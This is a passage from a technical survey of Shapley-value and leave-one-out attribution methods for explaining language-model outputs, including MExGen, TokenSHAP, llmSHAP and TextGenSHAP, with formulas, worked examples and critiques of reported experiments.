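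An analyst who cares about correctness can base the score on the right answer instead of the model's reply. In *RepoShapley*, Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this for code completion, where the units are snippets retrieved from other files. They tried three scores: the log-probability of the true code, whether the generated code matched it exactly, and how similar the two were as strings. Log-probability led to the best completions when they used the credits to train a model to select snippets. With exact match, a snippet that makes the right code much more likely still gets no credit if the output has one wrong character.

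### From sentences to phrases

MExGen limits computation by starting with large units. It first computes a credit for each sentence and rescales the credits so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. It then splits a sentence into phrases or words only if the sentence is among the k highest and its rescaled credit reaches a threshold. The other sentences stay whole, and MExGen computes credits again for the mixed set. In an article of 20 sentences with five phrases each, splitting three sentences into phrases produces 32 units, while splitting all of them would produce 100.

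Three attribution methods can supply the credits at each stage. One is leave-one-out. Another, L-SHAP, adapts the Shapley value by removing only units near the one that receives credit. If Nᵢ contains the units up to M places away from unit i, the credit is

$$\xi_i = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A \subseteq N_i,\ |A| \le K} \binom{|N_i|}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl[v(U \setminus A) - v(U \setminus (A \cup \{i\}))\bigr]$$

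A is the set of missing neighbours, and K is the largest number of neighbours that may be missing at once. With M = 1 and K = 2, a unit in the middle of the text has two neighbours and four possible sets A. Its credit is then its exact Shapley value in a small game where only these three units can be removed and the rest of the document stays fixed.

Each unit has its own small game, so the credits no longer have to add up to v(U) − v(∅). The restriction also brings back a weakness of leave-one-out. If two distant sentences state the same fact, L-SHAP never removes both, so each can score close to zero. But L-SHAP avoids the nearly empty prompts that distorted some of Mohammadi's credits.

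The third method, C-LIME, modifies LIME, an older technique that approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a linear function. C-LIME deletes up to two or three units at random, records the scores, and looks for weights w that minimize

$$\sum_{j} \pi(z_j)\bigl(w \cdot z_j - v_j\bigr)^2$$

Each zⱼ is a list of ones and zeros marking which units are present in sample j, vⱼ is the sample's score, and π controls how much the sample counts. The fitted weights are the credits. LIME normally uses thousands of samples, but C-LIME uses five or ten per unit. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM Research that now includes C-LIME and L-SHAP, for models whether or not their probabilities are available.

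### How far the scalarizers agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two sets of news articles, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were small or are now old: DistilBART (306 million parameters), Flan-T5-Large (770 million), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tests used 500 or 1,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

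For DistilBART's summaries of XSUM articles, the text-only scalarizers ranked the units similarly. With C-LIME, their rank correlations with one another ran from 0.68 to 0.95, but their correlations with Log Prob were only 0.43 to 0.58. The highest correlation, between BART and SUMM, is weak evidence of agreement because both used the same scoring model. The text-only scores probably differ from Log Prob because they depend on regenerated text, which can stay the same even when the original output becomes less probable.

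On SQuAD, also with C-LIME, the rank correlations with Log Prob were lower still, at 0.37 to 0.39, but the cosine similarities between the same lists of credits were 0.82 to 0.86. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest credits, while rank correlation depends on the order of all the units. The scalarizers therefore probably gave similar credits to the few words that mattered most and ordered the rest differently. A reader who wants only the top sentence may get the same answer from either kind of score. The choice of score still matters when probabilities are available. Using a gradient-based method, Nguyen found a rank correlation of just 0.47 between credits for a token's probability and credits for its log-probability.

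### The deletion test

To test faithfulness, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted units in order of credit per token until a fifth of the text was gone, and plotted the fall in the score. A ranking that puts the most influential text first produces a steep curve with a large area under it. The table gives this area for five of the eight combinations. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's usual algorithm for text, received at least as many model calls as MExGen. The rows can't be compared because the score differs between models.

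| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three MExGen variants beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations. But the leave-one-out variant, which never removes two units together, was within 2.5 points of the best variant in every combination. Most of the advantage therefore comes from something the three share, such as dividing the text into sentences and phrases and staying close to the full document. For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three also used leave-one-out in the first stage to pick the sentences.

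The test favours methods that make small deletions, because it never removes much more than 20% of the text. PartitionSHAP removes larger parts of the document. For Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, MExGen's curves were higher for the first 5% of tokens, but PartitionSHAP did better over the whole range. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP may have done better because of its larger deletions.

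The choice of scalarizer mattered in this test too. Each scalarizer usually did best when it was also used to measure the damage. Log Prob also did well under the other measures, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it when probabilities are available.

The MExGen paper also had two models each rank the numbered parts of an article by their importance for the summary it had just written. For Granite-3.3-8B on XSUM, the model's ranking had an area of 9.5, compared with about 19 for MExGen with Log Prob. The gap was much smaller for the larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, scored with BART, at 13.5 compared with 14.1 for C-LIME.

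### What human judges preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues got different results from a user study of 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants saw DistilBART summaries with the source articles coloured according to the credits. They compared explanations in pairs and chose the one that better explained how the model had produced the summary. BERT beat Log Prob by 57% to 35% on this question, and by 64% to 31% when participants were asked which they preferred. They also rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP, although the deletion test had found almost no difference (13.6 and 13.8).

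The participants' ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although these two methods had the largest difference in that test, scoring 13.6 and 9.4. The participants saw only an article and a summary, so they could judge whether the coloured passages looked like a sensible source for the summary, but they could not check what the model would write if a sentence were missing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures perceived faithfulness, but also conclude that in some cases "there may be no loss in having text-only access". The ratings cannot support that conclusion, because an explanation may look convincing and still highlight text that the model did not need.

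Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a more demanding test of usefulness. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same SQuAD paragraph. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Naming the sentence that MExGen ranked highest raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the highest-ranked word changed it by −1.1 to 0.6 points.

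Sentences were the more useful unit here. But when the explanation named both the top sentence and its top word, the gain was only 8 to 9 points. Adding the word removed no information, so part of the effect must depend on how the predicting model processes the explanation.

### Comparing whole distributions

Log Prob follows the probability of one reply. If a model chooses among a few classes, the analyst can compare its probabilities for all of them. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to classify rows of a table written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". It predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a patient had heart disease. The units are whole fields, which they delete from the row. The value function is

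$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_U, P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

P_U and P_S are the class probabilities for the full and the reduced row. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from their average, Q = (P_U + P_S)/2. The KL divergence of P from Q is Σ P log(P/Q), summed over the classes. The score is 1 if the probabilities stay the same and 0 if they do not overlap.

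Chaudhary and colleagues then recomputed the credits for the same test cases, first with the KL divergence between P_U and P_S and then with the L1 distance, Σ|P_U − P_S|. They deleted fields in the order given by each version and plotted the fall in the model's confidence. They do not report how much the rankings changed or say which distance works best.

Suppose a model assigns "high income" a probability of 0.9 given the full row, 0.8 without one field, and 0.6 without another.

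| Distance | Fall to 0.8 | Fall to 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| KL | 0.037 | 0.226 | 6.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.010 | 0.063 | 6.4 |

All three distances rank the second field higher, but KL and Jensen–Shannon give more weight to large shifts. When the method averages over many coalitions, a field with one large effect can therefore rank above a field with several moderate ones. None of the distances shows the direction of a shift. If removing one field raises a probability from 0.7 to 0.8 and removing another lowers it to 0.6, both removals lower v, although the fields have opposite effects on the prediction. Text similarity has the same limitation.

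The credits in TabSHAP are also only approximately Shapley values. For each field, the method takes the average score of the sampled coalitions that include it and subtracts the average score of those that don't. This gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the results can differ even if the sample contains every coalition. The method then shifts the credits so that the lowest is zero, which removes any negative values, and rescales them to sum to 1.

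For longer replies, *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position of the fixed reply and sums the results. The method removes one sentence at a time, so it is a form of leave-one-out.

### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a model learned in training where Beyoncé was born. It gives the answer "Houston" a probability of 0.90 without any passage and 0.95 with a passage that states the fact, so the passage adds 0.05 to the log-probability. For a model that had never encountered the fact, the same passage might raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.95, which would add 4.55. If the passage is the only unit being scored, efficiency requires its credit to equal the amount it adds.

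Shapley values can account for a fact that appears in two passages, because some coalitions contain only one of the passages or neither. This doesn't work for a fact stored in the model's weights, because the analyst can't delete it, so it is present in every coalition and in the base value.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the problem by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts to add to the models' knowledge. Their test set, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts kept out of the fine-tuning. They ran four attribution methods on each model before and after fine-tuning: Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite, two methods based on leave-one-out (AttriBoT and TracLLM), and TokenShapley.

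Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning with a measure that gives more weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical lists. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some methods hardly preserved the order. The scores of the three methods that use the reply's log-probability also shifted downward after fine-tuning. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of this came from the new knowledge and how much from fine-tuning in general.

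They also adapted the methods to label each passage as new information or information already in the model's weights. The adaptations assume that if a relevant passage has little effect, the model already knew what it says. The labels were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing, and the best method reached 52%. A low score could also mean that the passage was irrelevant or that another passage contained the same information.

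The usual tests of context attribution do not reveal this problem. They delete the highest-ranked passages and measure the fall in the reply's log-probability, or check whether the credits predict the effect of random deletions. If the model already knows a fact, deleting the passage that states it changes the log-probability little, so a method that gave the passage a low score passes. The deletion test for MExGen works the same way.

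Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful and argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank whatever the model has learned. Removal methods can't guarantee this, because they measure only how much a passage influences the reply. The low credit in the Houston example measures that influence correctly, since this model would almost certainly have given the same answer anyway, but it would mislead someone who used it to choose citations or discard evidence. If the base value shows that the reply is already highly probable without the documents, low credits are weak evidence that the documents don't support it.

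Separating memory from context requires examples where the source of the answer is known. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), Brink, Boer and Ulmer extensively test a model's stored knowledge, then construct pairs of examples that make the model answer either from the context or from that knowledge. Only one source is available in each case, so the examples need no manual labels.

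### TokenShapley and its nearest-neighbour model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds a second, much simpler predictor from the context instead of dividing the language model's own score. For each token in the context, it stores the hidden state of the preceding text, which is the list of numbers inside a network that represents that text. To explain a token of the reply, it finds the stored states most similar to the hidden state of the question and the reply so far. The tokens that followed those states in the context then vote on the next token.

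The value function is 1 if the vote matches the reply token and 0 otherwise. Xiao and colleagues use a single neighbour in their experiments, so v(S) depends only on whether the nearest stored state in S was followed by the reply token. Suppose the reply token is "Houston" and the context supplies three candidates, from nearest to farthest: "Houston", "Dallas" and another "Houston". Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. "Dallas" gets a negative value because, when the nearest "Houston" is missing, it decides the vote instead of the more distant "Houston". The three values add up to 1, the value of v with all three candidates present.

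These are exact Shapley values, and they satisfy the axioms for the nearest-neighbour vote. They take little compute because the language model never has to run on a reduced prompt, but for the same reason they do not measure what the model would have generated without a passage. A passage that contains "Houston" after similar words can get full credit even if the model relied on memory, and a paraphrase that avoids the word gets no credit for that token.

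TokenShapley does well at finding where an answer appears in the context. On QuoteSum, where people have marked the passage behind each short answer, it identified the right passage in 91% to 93% of cases, compared with 76% to 84% for a method that compares hidden states directly. It does less well at predicting the effect of deletions. Trinh and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Deleting the text TokenShapley ranked highest lowered the reply's log-probability by 0.88, compared with 41.66 for the text ContextCite ranked highest.

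Stored knowledge still affects the credits to some extent. Fine-tuning changed the distribution of TokenShapley's scores only slightly, but the agreement between its rankings before and after was only 0.42 to 0.46, probably because fine-tuning also changes the hidden states.

*MaxShapley* (2025) measures support more directly, using a language model as judge. It splits the displayed answer into key points, has the judge rate how well each source supports each point, and calculates the value of every combination of sources from these ratings. Having the judge rate a whole new answer for every combination gave unstable credits. A source can earn credit for a fact the model could have stated without it, because credit depends on how well the source supports the answer, not on how much it influenced the answer.

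## Random replies and closed models: TokenSHAP and llmSHAP

In the MExGen experiments, the models always picked the most probable token, so a prompt always produced the same reply. Commercial chatbots usually draw tokens at random from the model's probabilities, and many don't reveal those probabilities. Without them, an analyst can only send altered prompts and read the replies. A reply may differ from the original because a word is missing from the prompt or because the model drew different tokens.

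### How TokenSHAP scores a token

TokenSHAP (2024) was an early method for models that return only text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt split the prompt into tokens or longer strings and record the reply to the full prompt. They then delete tokens and have the model answer again. The altered prompts include every prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random sample of other coalitions. A setting called the sampling ratio determines the size of the sample. The value v(S) is the cosine similarity between the new reply and the original, based on word counts that give common words less weight. The score of token i is

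$$\hat\phi_i = \operatorname{mean}\{v(S) : i \in S\} - \operatorname{mean}\{v(S) : i \notin S\}$$

where both means run over the coalitions tried. A last step normalizes the scores.

This formula gives every coalition the same weight, as TabSHAP's does, instead of using Shapley weights. Over all coalitions, it would yield the Banzhaf value. Suppose a reply scores 1 if three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but the difference of means gives each word 1/4, so the three values add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

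The result is further from a Shapley value if the sample contains only the leave-one-out prompts. Let sᵢ be the similarity when token i is missing, and s̄ the mean of these similarities over all n tokens. The formula then becomes

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar s - s_i)$$

These scores rank the tokens as leave-one-out does, but they always add up to zero. A token whose removal changes nothing gets a negative score if any other token matters. For the film review with its original values, "not" gets 1.5 and "good" gets −1.5, while their Shapley values are 1.75 and 0.25. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) proves that ordinary leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values either, except in a degenerate case.

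The printed algorithm samples no prompts beyond the leave-one-out ones. It sets the total number of prompts to the smaller of n and r(2ⁿ − 1), where r is the sampling ratio, and samples only the excess over n, which is always zero. The text and the experiments include additional prompts, so "min" is probably a misprint for "max". Even with "max", the number of replies grows exponentially with prompt length, and a 20-token prompt at a ratio of 0.1 needs more than 100,000. Random orderings give an unbiased estimate, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They also let the analyst choose the number of replies freely.

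### How well TokenSHAP was tested

Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models, and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the original ones. The mean difference in score was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings by Llama 3, and 0.017 for random scores.

Random scores should show no difference on average, so half of TokenSHAP's advantage may come from chance or from the way the scores were pooled. For instance, normalized scores tend to be larger in short prompts, which could favour the original words if the pool included prompts without insertions. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts or a margin of error. An inserted word can also change the reply, and a high score would then be correct.

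Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, dealt with this last problem in FeatureSHAP, their method for scoring larger parts of a programming prompt, such as the task description or a constraint. They inserted only text that left the model's output unchanged, and FeatureSHAP gave it negligible scores. They checked this only with the complete prompt, so the text could still affect the output when other parts are missing, in which case it would deserve some Shapley credit.

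A second TokenSHAP experiment compared estimates at different sampling ratios with "true" values computed from all combinations. Adding a few random coalitions to the leave-one-out prompts made the estimates noisier without making them much more accurate. The estimates became more accurate than those at low ratios only when the ratio reached about 0.4, or 40% of all combinations. If the "true" values came from the same difference of means, the experiment measured how quickly the estimates approach Banzhaf values. The paper reports no test with people to support the abstract's claim of better agreement with human judgments.

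*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025), a later paper, does state the Shapley weights. The units are the tools an AI agent may call, such as a calculator or a stock-price service. Removing a tool leaves an ordinary agent with fewer tools, so the prompts stay natural. Horovicz ran the method three times on nine questions with three tools available, using GPT-4o-mini, and the credits had a mean cosine similarity of 0.945 between runs. For one arithmetic question, however, the calculator's credit ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. Cosine similarity can hide such differences because it depends mostly on the largest credits. Each run sampled both coalitions and replies, so the experiment can't separate these two sources of variation.

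### Drawing the same coalition twice

Naudot and colleagues examined how random replies affect the Shapley axioms. In llmSHAP, a coalition S has a distribution of possible scores instead of a single value. The software samples one reply and uses its score, or samples several and averages their scores. In the basic version, it samples again each time S appears in the Shapley formula.

Suppose the film review's value function is now the similarity of a new reply to the original reply. The score is 0.2 for the empty review, 0.3 for "good" alone and 1 for both words. The reply to "not" alone varies, so its score is 0.6 when the software computes the credit for "not" and 0.4 when the software computes the credit for "good".

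| Scores used for "not" alone | Credit for "not" | Credit for "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 both times | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 both times | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The two credits should add up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The value of "not" alone has weight +1/2 in the credit for "not" and −1/2 in the credit for "good". These terms cancel if both credits use the same value, but here the first uses 0.6 and the second uses 0.4, which leaves (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1 in the total.

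The value of a coalition of s units (neither empty nor full) appears n times in the sum of all n units' credits. It has a positive sign in the credits of its s members and a negative sign in those of the other n − s units. The positive and negative weights each add up to s!(n − s)!/n!, so the terms cancel if the value is the same each time. Efficiency depends on this cancellation, and drawing a fresh reply each time breaks it.

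*Caching* restores it by storing each coalition's score when it is first computed and reusing that score in every later calculation. The stored scores form an ordinary value function, so all the axioms apply to them, as in the last two rows of the table.

Efficiency also holds on average without caching. Let v̄(S) be the mean score over all possible replies. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts scores with fixed weights, so the expected credit of each unit is its Shapley value under v̄. Therefore

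$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\phi_i] = \bar v(U) - \bar v(\varnothing)$$

The error in any one total is noise with a mean of zero, and averaging over more draws makes it smaller.

### What caching leaves unchanged

Naudot and colleagues compare four variants. The table gives their results on the axioms and the number of model calls each variant needs when each score uses one reply. The sliding window, described below, has width w.

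| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls | Calls for 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh draws | No | Yes | Yes | 2ⁿ·n | 10,240 |
| Shapley, cached | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes | 2ʷ for each of n − w + 1 windows | 64 (w = 3) |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | n + 1 | 11 |

The figure of 2ʷ calls per window assumes that the software reuses replies within the window.

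"Yes" under null player means that a unit gets zero credit if adding it leaves every *observed* score unchanged. Naudot and colleagues state this condition, but random replies will rarely meet it. If the model ignores a word, the replies with and without that word come from the same distribution, but two sampled replies can still differ. The word then gets nonzero credit, with or without caching.

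The size of this error follows from the variance of a weighted sum, which *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) works out for random payoffs in general. Suppose each coalition's score varies independently with standard deviation σ. For a word the model ignores,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}$$

With ten units, the standard deviation of the credit is 0.22σ. If σ is 0.1, an irrelevant word typically gets a credit of about 0.02, positive or negative. If the full and empty prompts differ by 0.5, the average credit is 0.05, so the error is large enough to affect the ranking.

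Caching does not reduce this error. The formula for a single unit uses each coalition only once, so that unit's credit has the same distribution with or without caching. Caching only links the errors of different units so that they cancel in the total. Naudot and colleagues warn that it may also make the model seem less random to users than it is. In the film review, the credits for "not" and "good" are either 0.55 and 0.25 or 0.45 and 0.35, depending on which reply the software stored. Each pair adds up to exactly 0.8, and a user who sees only one pair cannot tell that the other was possible.

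Averaging several replies per coalition reduces the error, and it also restores efficiency if the software stores each average and reuses it. Naudot and colleagues say that it does not restore efficiency, which is true if the software computes a new average each time. With ten symptoms, drawing a new reply each time a coalition is used takes 10,240 calls, and each credit uses only one reply per coalition. The same number of calls could provide ten replies for each of the 1,024 coalitions. Storing their averages would make efficiency exact and divide the noise in each credit by about three (√10).

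The original reply is also a random draw, so it needs the same care. Suppose that replies to the full prompt are 0.85 similar to one another on average, and that none of the prompt's five words matters. If the analyst compares the original reply with itself, v(U) is 1, while every other coalition scores about 0.85. Efficiency and symmetry then give each word a credit of about 0.03, although removing any of them has no effect. Scoring the full prompt with newly drawn replies removes this false credit. The results still depend on which reply served as the original, so a careful analyst would repeat the calculation with several originals.

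### A sliding window over the units

The sliding-window variant of llmSHAP uses fewer model calls by removing only nearby units together. It computes Shapley values for the units in a window of w neighbouring units and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. The window then moves by one unit, and each unit's final credit is the average of its Shapley values over the windows that contain it. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley value. L-SHAP, one of the MExGen methods, also removes only neighbours, but it centres the neighbourhood on the unit that receives credit.

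Naudot and colleagues show that the window breaks efficiency and symmetry, using a game with four units, a, b, c and d, and a window of width 2. The value is 1 for {a, b} and for {b, c}, 2 for all four units, and 0 for every other coalition. The paper calculates local values without the units outside the window, although its algorithm keeps those units in the prompt.

When the units outside the window are kept, every coalition for the window {a, b} contains c and d. The value is 2 if a and b are both present and 0 otherwise, so each gets 1. In the same way, b and c each get 1 in the window {b, c}. In the window {c, d}, the value is 1 with only a and b, 0 when either c or d is added, and 2 when both are, so c and d each get (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2. Averaging over the two windows that contain c gives it a credit of 3/4.

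| Unit | Printed in the paper | Following the paper's algorithm | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| c | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| d | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Total | 5/4 | 13/4 | 2 |

The paper's conclusion still holds after the correction. The total is still wrong, and a and c still get different credits even though they are interchangeable in the game. But the algorithm's credits add up to too much, whereas the printed credits add up to too little. Like leave-one-out, the sliding window counts joint effects more than once.

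The asymmetry between a and c comes from their positions, since a appears in one window and c in two. Neighbouring words in a sentence often belong together, so a window may be a reasonable shortcut there. But a list of symptoms usually has no natural order, and rearranging it could change the credits even if the model's replies stayed the same.

### The symptom experiment

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on lists of 4 to 10 symptoms from a public dataset. They asked gpt-4.1-mini which disease or condition the patient most likely had, and treated each symptom as a unit. They set the temperature to 0.2 (lower temperatures reduce randomness by favouring the most probable tokens). They scored each new reply by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the reply for the full list.

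The reference credits came from the Shapley version with fresh draws. The cached version stayed closest to them across list lengths, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two methods.

The reference credits are random, so a method can disagree with them without being wrong. Each cached credit has the same distribution as the corresponding reference credit, so comparing the cached and reference versions is close to comparing two runs of one method. Their agreement shows roughly how much agreement is possible at this level of randomness. A method that agrees clearly less with the reference credits is probably making errors of its own.

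Naudot and colleagues also ran the experiment at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, which should remove most of the noise. However, these credits describe the model at temperature 0, and a user who runs it at a higher temperature may see replies that the analysis didn't cover.

### Separating the effect of a word from chance

A single new reply is weak evidence of a word's effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and changing a word in the prompt lowers the share of "yes" answers to 50%. Two replies to the original prompt differ 42% of the time, and a reply to the original prompt differs from a reply to the changed one 50% of the time, so the analyst has to compare distributions of replies.

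Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, do this with *distribution-based sensitivity analysis*. They replace a word with close alternatives, such as synonyms suggested by another language model. The example code draws 40 replies to the original prompt and 40 to each changed one, and converts them all into embeddings. The effect is the *energy distance*:

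$$E = 2\,\overline{d}(Y, Y') - \overline{d}(Y, Y) - \overline{d}(Y', Y')$$

Y and Y′ are the two sets of replies, and d̄ is the mean distance over pairs of replies. Subtracting the last two terms removes the variation among replies to the same prompt. If the distance between "yes" and "no" is 1, the expected result in the example is 2 × 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.50 = 0.08.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. It mixes the 80 replies, divides them at random into two groups of 40, and recomputes the distance, repeating this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of these divisions whose distance is at least as large as the observed one. The test requires no new model calls. A companion paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), explains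 that the test must shuffle the replies rather than the similarities between pairs, because each reply occurs in many pairs and the similarities are therefore not independent.

In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but the test may have missed real effects. With 40 replies per prompt, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the drop from 70% to 50% slightly less than half the time. The example still shows a weakness of coloured word maps, since some word always has the highest score, even if all the differences are due to chance.

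The same caution applies to Rauba and colleagues' comparison of seven models. The rank correlations between the models' word scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that the models are sensitive to different words, but noise alone would also produce low correlations. Comparing two runs of one model would show how much of the disagreement noise explains.

Distribution-based sensitivity analysis changes one word at a time, as leave-one-out does, so it is not a Shapley method. Replacing a word with a synonym measures sensitivity to wording, so it can miss even a heavy dependence on information that both words convey. But an analyst could use the same idea to give Shapley credits a margin of error, by computing them several times from independent replies and reporting how much they vary.

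*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), an audit of citations in AI search, provides more recent evidence on the size of the noise. Selvam and Ghosh recorded searches by a GPT-5.4 agent, then had the model rewrite only the final answer, with the earlier steps fixed. They presented one retrieved document with headings and lists in some versions and as plain prose in others. The document received an average of 0.50 more citations per answer when it had headings and lists (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84).

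Selvam and Ghosh generated the answers again for 30 groups of related queries. The average effect hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.55. But 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the document changed, and random decoding accounted for an estimated 45% of the variance in effects between groups. Averaging five answers per version would reduce that share to about 14%. One reply per coalition may therefore be enough for a claim about many prompts, but explaining a particular reply requires repeated sampling.

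When the model's probabilities are available, the analyst can avoid most of this noise. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that prompt a model 500 times, select the most frequent reply, and use fixed-reply scoring to compute all credits for that reply. Randomness then affects only the choice of reply. This works best for short answers, because 500 long replies may well all differ.

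## Long documents and grouped words: TextGenSHAP

A system that answers questions from retrieved documents may give the model thousands of tokens. If each of 5,000 tokens is treated as a unit, one random ordering takes about 5,000 model runs, and a usable estimate averages many orderings. Enouen and colleagues designed TextGenSHAP in 2023 for inputs of this size. They tested it on T5, a family of Google models in which one network, the *encoder*, reads the input and another, the *decoder*, writes the answer.

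A second difficulty is that the analyst doesn't know in advance which answers the model will give. A question-answering model may reply "Houston" to the full text, "Texas" when one passage is missing, and something else when most passages are missing.

### Counting votes for an answer

TextGenSHAP borrows its solution from the theory of voting. When a committee votes on a motion, the Shapley value of a member is the share of orderings in which that member's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. TextGenSHAP treats answers as the candidates, and a word earns credit for an answer when restoring the word makes that answer more likely. For an answer y, the credit is

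$$\phi_i^{+}(y) = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\max\bigl(0,\; p(y \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - p(y \mid x_S)\bigr)$$

If the model always picks the most probable token, each coalition counts as one whole vote for the answer it produces. A word's credit for an answer y is then the share of orderings in which restoring the word switches the answer to y. There is no need to list the answers beforehand, because an answer that has not appeared has no votes.

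Taking only the positive changes makes no difference in a committee, where one more supporter never turns a victory into a defeat, but adding a word to a prompt can make an answer less likely. Suppose a prompt has two words, a and b, and the probability of the answer is v(∅) = 0.5, v(a) = 0.9, v(b) = 0.1 and v(ab) = 0.5. In both orderings, a adds 0.4 and b subtracts 0.4, so the ordinary Shapley values are 0.4 and −0.4. With positive parts only, they are 0.4 and 0, so the harmful word gets the same credit as a word the model ignores. This also violates efficiency, because the credits add up to 0.4 even though the full prompt and the empty one give the answer the same probability. Linearity fails too, because the positive part of a sum can differ from the sum of the positive parts.

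The effect of b can still appear in the credits for other answers. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when b lowers the probability of one answer, it raises the total probability of the others. If there is only one alternative, b has a credit of 0.4 for that alternative. Readers will miss this if they see only the credits for the displayed answer. Reporting the average rise and the average fall for each word would also preserve this information, and subtracting the fall from the rise would give the ordinary Shapley value.

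Taking positive parts also makes random error harder to remove. Suppose each coalition's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. For a word the model ignores, the ordinary credit averages zero, but the positive-part credit averages about 0.06, and averaging over more orderings does not reduce it. In a document with thousands of irrelevant words, many would receive such credit.

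Enouen and colleagues also offer a variant based on the *Banzhaf value*, the equal-weight average that TokenSHAP's formula would yield over all coalitions:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The TextGenSHAP variant again keeps only the positive changes. Weighting all coalitions equally is the same as including each of the other units with probability one half, so in a long document nearly every coalition contains about half of them. With 100 other passages, 95% of coalitions contain between 40 and 60. The Shapley value instead gives coalitions of two passages the same total weight as coalitions of fifty.

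The difference matters when documents repeat one another. If five passages state the same fact and any one of them is enough for the answer, each has a Shapley value of 1/5. Each has a Banzhaf value of only 1/16, because a passage affects the answer only when the coin tosses remove all four others. A search for supporting evidence with a fixed cut-off for Banzhaf values could therefore miss well-supported facts.

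### From passages to words

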